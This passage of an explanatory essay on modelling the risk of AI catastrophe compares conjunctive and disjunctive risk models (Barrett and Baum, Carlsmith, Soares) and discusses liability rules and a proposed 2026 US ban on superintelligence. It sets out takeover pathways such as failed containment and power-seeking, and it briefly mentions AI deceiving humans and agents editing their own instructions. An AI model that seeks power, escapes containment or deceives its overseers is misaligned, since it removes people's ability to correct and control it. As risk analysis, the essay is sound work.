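Removing the model's own goals would lower the risk of failure in each deployment to about 0.00066, and the chance of at least one failure across 1,000 deployments to 48%. Across 10,000 deployments, that chance would be above 99.8% with or without the removal. To keep it below 1% across 1,000 deployments, developers would have to cut the risk of each to about 0.00001, a 99% reduction. A safeguard that prevents a third of the risk is worth having in one deployment, but it is far too weak to meet that target.

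The deployments are unlikely to be independent, however, because copies of one model share its flaws. In the extreme case, either every copy fails or none does, so the chance of at least one failure is only 0.1%, the same as for a single deployment. Shared causes therefore make it less likely that at least one system out of many fails, even though they make it more likely that several ingredients come together in one system. The lower figure is not very reassuring, because a failure in the extreme case would involve a thousand systems at once.

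The figure of 0.001 is also far too high for most products. An assistant that monitors its user's internet bill has neither the capability nor the access to take over anything, and adding a million more doesn't change that unless they can combine. The calculation better fits a smaller number of highly capable systems, each with wide access.

### Multiplying conditions

Published models of AI catastrophe use the same two gates. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and gains enough power to dominate the world. A catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

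1. An AI can become superintelligent in this way.
2. People build a "seed AI" that starts the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The second condition can be met in several ways, since the seed AI could have a new design, emulate a human brain or be of some other type. Preventing one type leaves the others possible, just as removing one source of goals leaves other sources. An AI that can only answer questions would fall under the third condition, because Barrett and Baum classify that restriction as a form of confinement.

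None of the six conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree is specifically about planning, persistence or self-initiation, so the tree can't show what removing one of them would achieve. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny isn't a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who counts the permanent loss of human influence as the catastrophe would need a different tree. They give no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain.

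Other writers have been more willing to argue about the total risk, and the EA Forum entry on risk models contrasts two of them. In 2021 Carlsmith modelled existential risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all be true. In 2022 Nate Soares described many conditions, any one of which could be enough for a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is therefore at most that of the least probable condition in Carlsmith's model, and at least that of the most probable condition in Soares's.

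Soares starts from what a good outcome would require. For example, the people working on safety must have a real influence on how developers build the AI, and there must be some way of using it that keeps the world from being destroyed. If success requires A, B and C together, failure requires only that one of them is missing:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C).

Any catastrophe can be described as a set of conditions that must all hold or as a set of alternative ways it could happen, so the choice of description doesn't settle how probable it is. For example, if each of ten independent conditions has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 90%.

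It is easy to go wrong when multiplying the chances of many conditions, an error sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who gives each of six conditions a 50% chance arrives at 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But each later figure should be the chance of that condition given that the earlier ones hold. If people have already built a very capable AI and failed to contain it, several of the remaining conditions may be likely. If the first condition has a 50% chance and each of the other five then has an 85% chance, the total is 22%. People also hesitate to call any condition nearly certain, and each extra condition they give a moderate chance lowers the result. They may leave out other routes to the same harm, too.

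The same mistake can exaggerate risk when someone multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for success. If six things must go right and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance of failure is 74%. But a careful society would probably get several of them right together. If the first has an 80% chance and each of the others has a 96% chance once the earlier ones have gone right, the chance of failure is only 35%.

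Carlsmith's form of argument and Soares's are easier to reconcile if Carlsmith's applies to a single project and Soares's to all projects over time. A project to build a powerful AI might end in catastrophe only if its AI seeks power, its developers fail to correct this, it gets access to the outside world and it is strong enough to win. If the chances of these are 40%, 50%, 50% and 50%, each given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Ten such projects, if independent, would have about a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe.

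That figure assumes nobody learns from one project to the next. If each project had half the risk of the one before, the total for all ten would be only about 10%. The risk per project could also rise, because later projects may be less careful or may build stronger AIs. Removing an ingredient works in the long run only if every project does it. If nine of the ten reduced their risk to zero and the tenth changed nothing, a 5% risk would remain.

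### Rules for combinations and rules for single traits

If nine projects voluntarily hold back, a tenth still might not, which is one argument for legal rules. Lawmakers can write a rule that applies only when dangerous properties occur together, or one that applies as soon as any of them appears.

Aguirre favours stricter rules for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its developers would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would have a "safe harbor" from this liability. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by removing one property, much as the conjunctive view recommends.

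The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

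The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence would also ban AI with any one of six characteristics that "could lead to" it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. The first characteristic is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

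The worked example can show how much it matters which of the two kinds of rule is used, and whether the rule applies to the model or to the whole deployed system. In this table, a deployment is dangerous if it has all four ingredients, and the suppliers are again independent.

| The rule applies if | Deployments covered | Dangerous deployments missed | Share of covered deployments that are not dangerous |
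|---|---|---|---|
| The model supplies all four | 6% | 80% | none |
| The model supplies at least one | 94% | 1% | 68% |
| The deployed system has all four | 31% | none | none |
| The deployed system has at least one | 99.6% | none | 69% |

A rule for combinations misses most of the danger if officials look only at the model, because other suppliers can add the missing ingredients. The third rule looks perfect only because the example assumes that the four ingredients are exactly what matters and that officials can see all of them. In practice, officials would have to inspect each deployment, and again whenever its operator added a tool or a timer.

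Aguirre partly anticipates the problem by counting a system as passive only if it stays passive after modest modification. Sanders and Casar, the ban's sponsors, also address it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published before the bill. The summary includes AI that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across many domains in its definition of superintelligence. Both tests require a judgment about what somebody else might build around the model.

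Liability may persuade a company to be careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and no court could collect after a successful takeover. Liability also does little about a user who turns a lawful tool into an agent and has no money to pay damages. Aguirre would therefore also impose hard limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, whatever properties a system has.

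The ban has the opposite weakness, because many useful systems have at least one of the traits it names. Read literally, a ban on AI with the capacity to deceive humans would cover a program that bluffs at poker. The OpenClaw agents were far from superintelligent, but they could edit their own instructions, which arguably counts as modifying their own functions. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and hoped for medical breakthroughs. But an AI that knows enough chemistry to design drugs might also help design a poison.

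Leading companies' current models probably already have the first trait. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, and Reason concludes that by their own account the bill would outlaw existing systems. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites further evidence from Anthropic, which reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

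The ban may cover such systems needlessly, depending on which catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The traits that Reason and Roll Call name are mostly capabilities, and they don't include lasting goals, memory or a habit of starting work unprompted. A ban on single capabilities is too broad if the danger is a takeover by an AI with its own goals, because it covers many systems without such goals, possibly including LawZero's Predictor. But if the danger is the power that AI gives to anyone who uses it, as Nielsen argues, the ban should cover a system without goals that can help design a biological weapon. Limiting capabilities also gives users and scaffolds less to build on if they supply the missing ingredients.

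Even so, the ban could miss gradual disempowerment and accidents that happen because many people rely on the same system. A model that schedules deliveries for a whole region might have none of the listed traits, and the same may be true of many systems that replace clerks and managers one job at a time.

The ban would also be permanent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Such a ban would bind only American projects, so a project abroad could still combine every ingredient.
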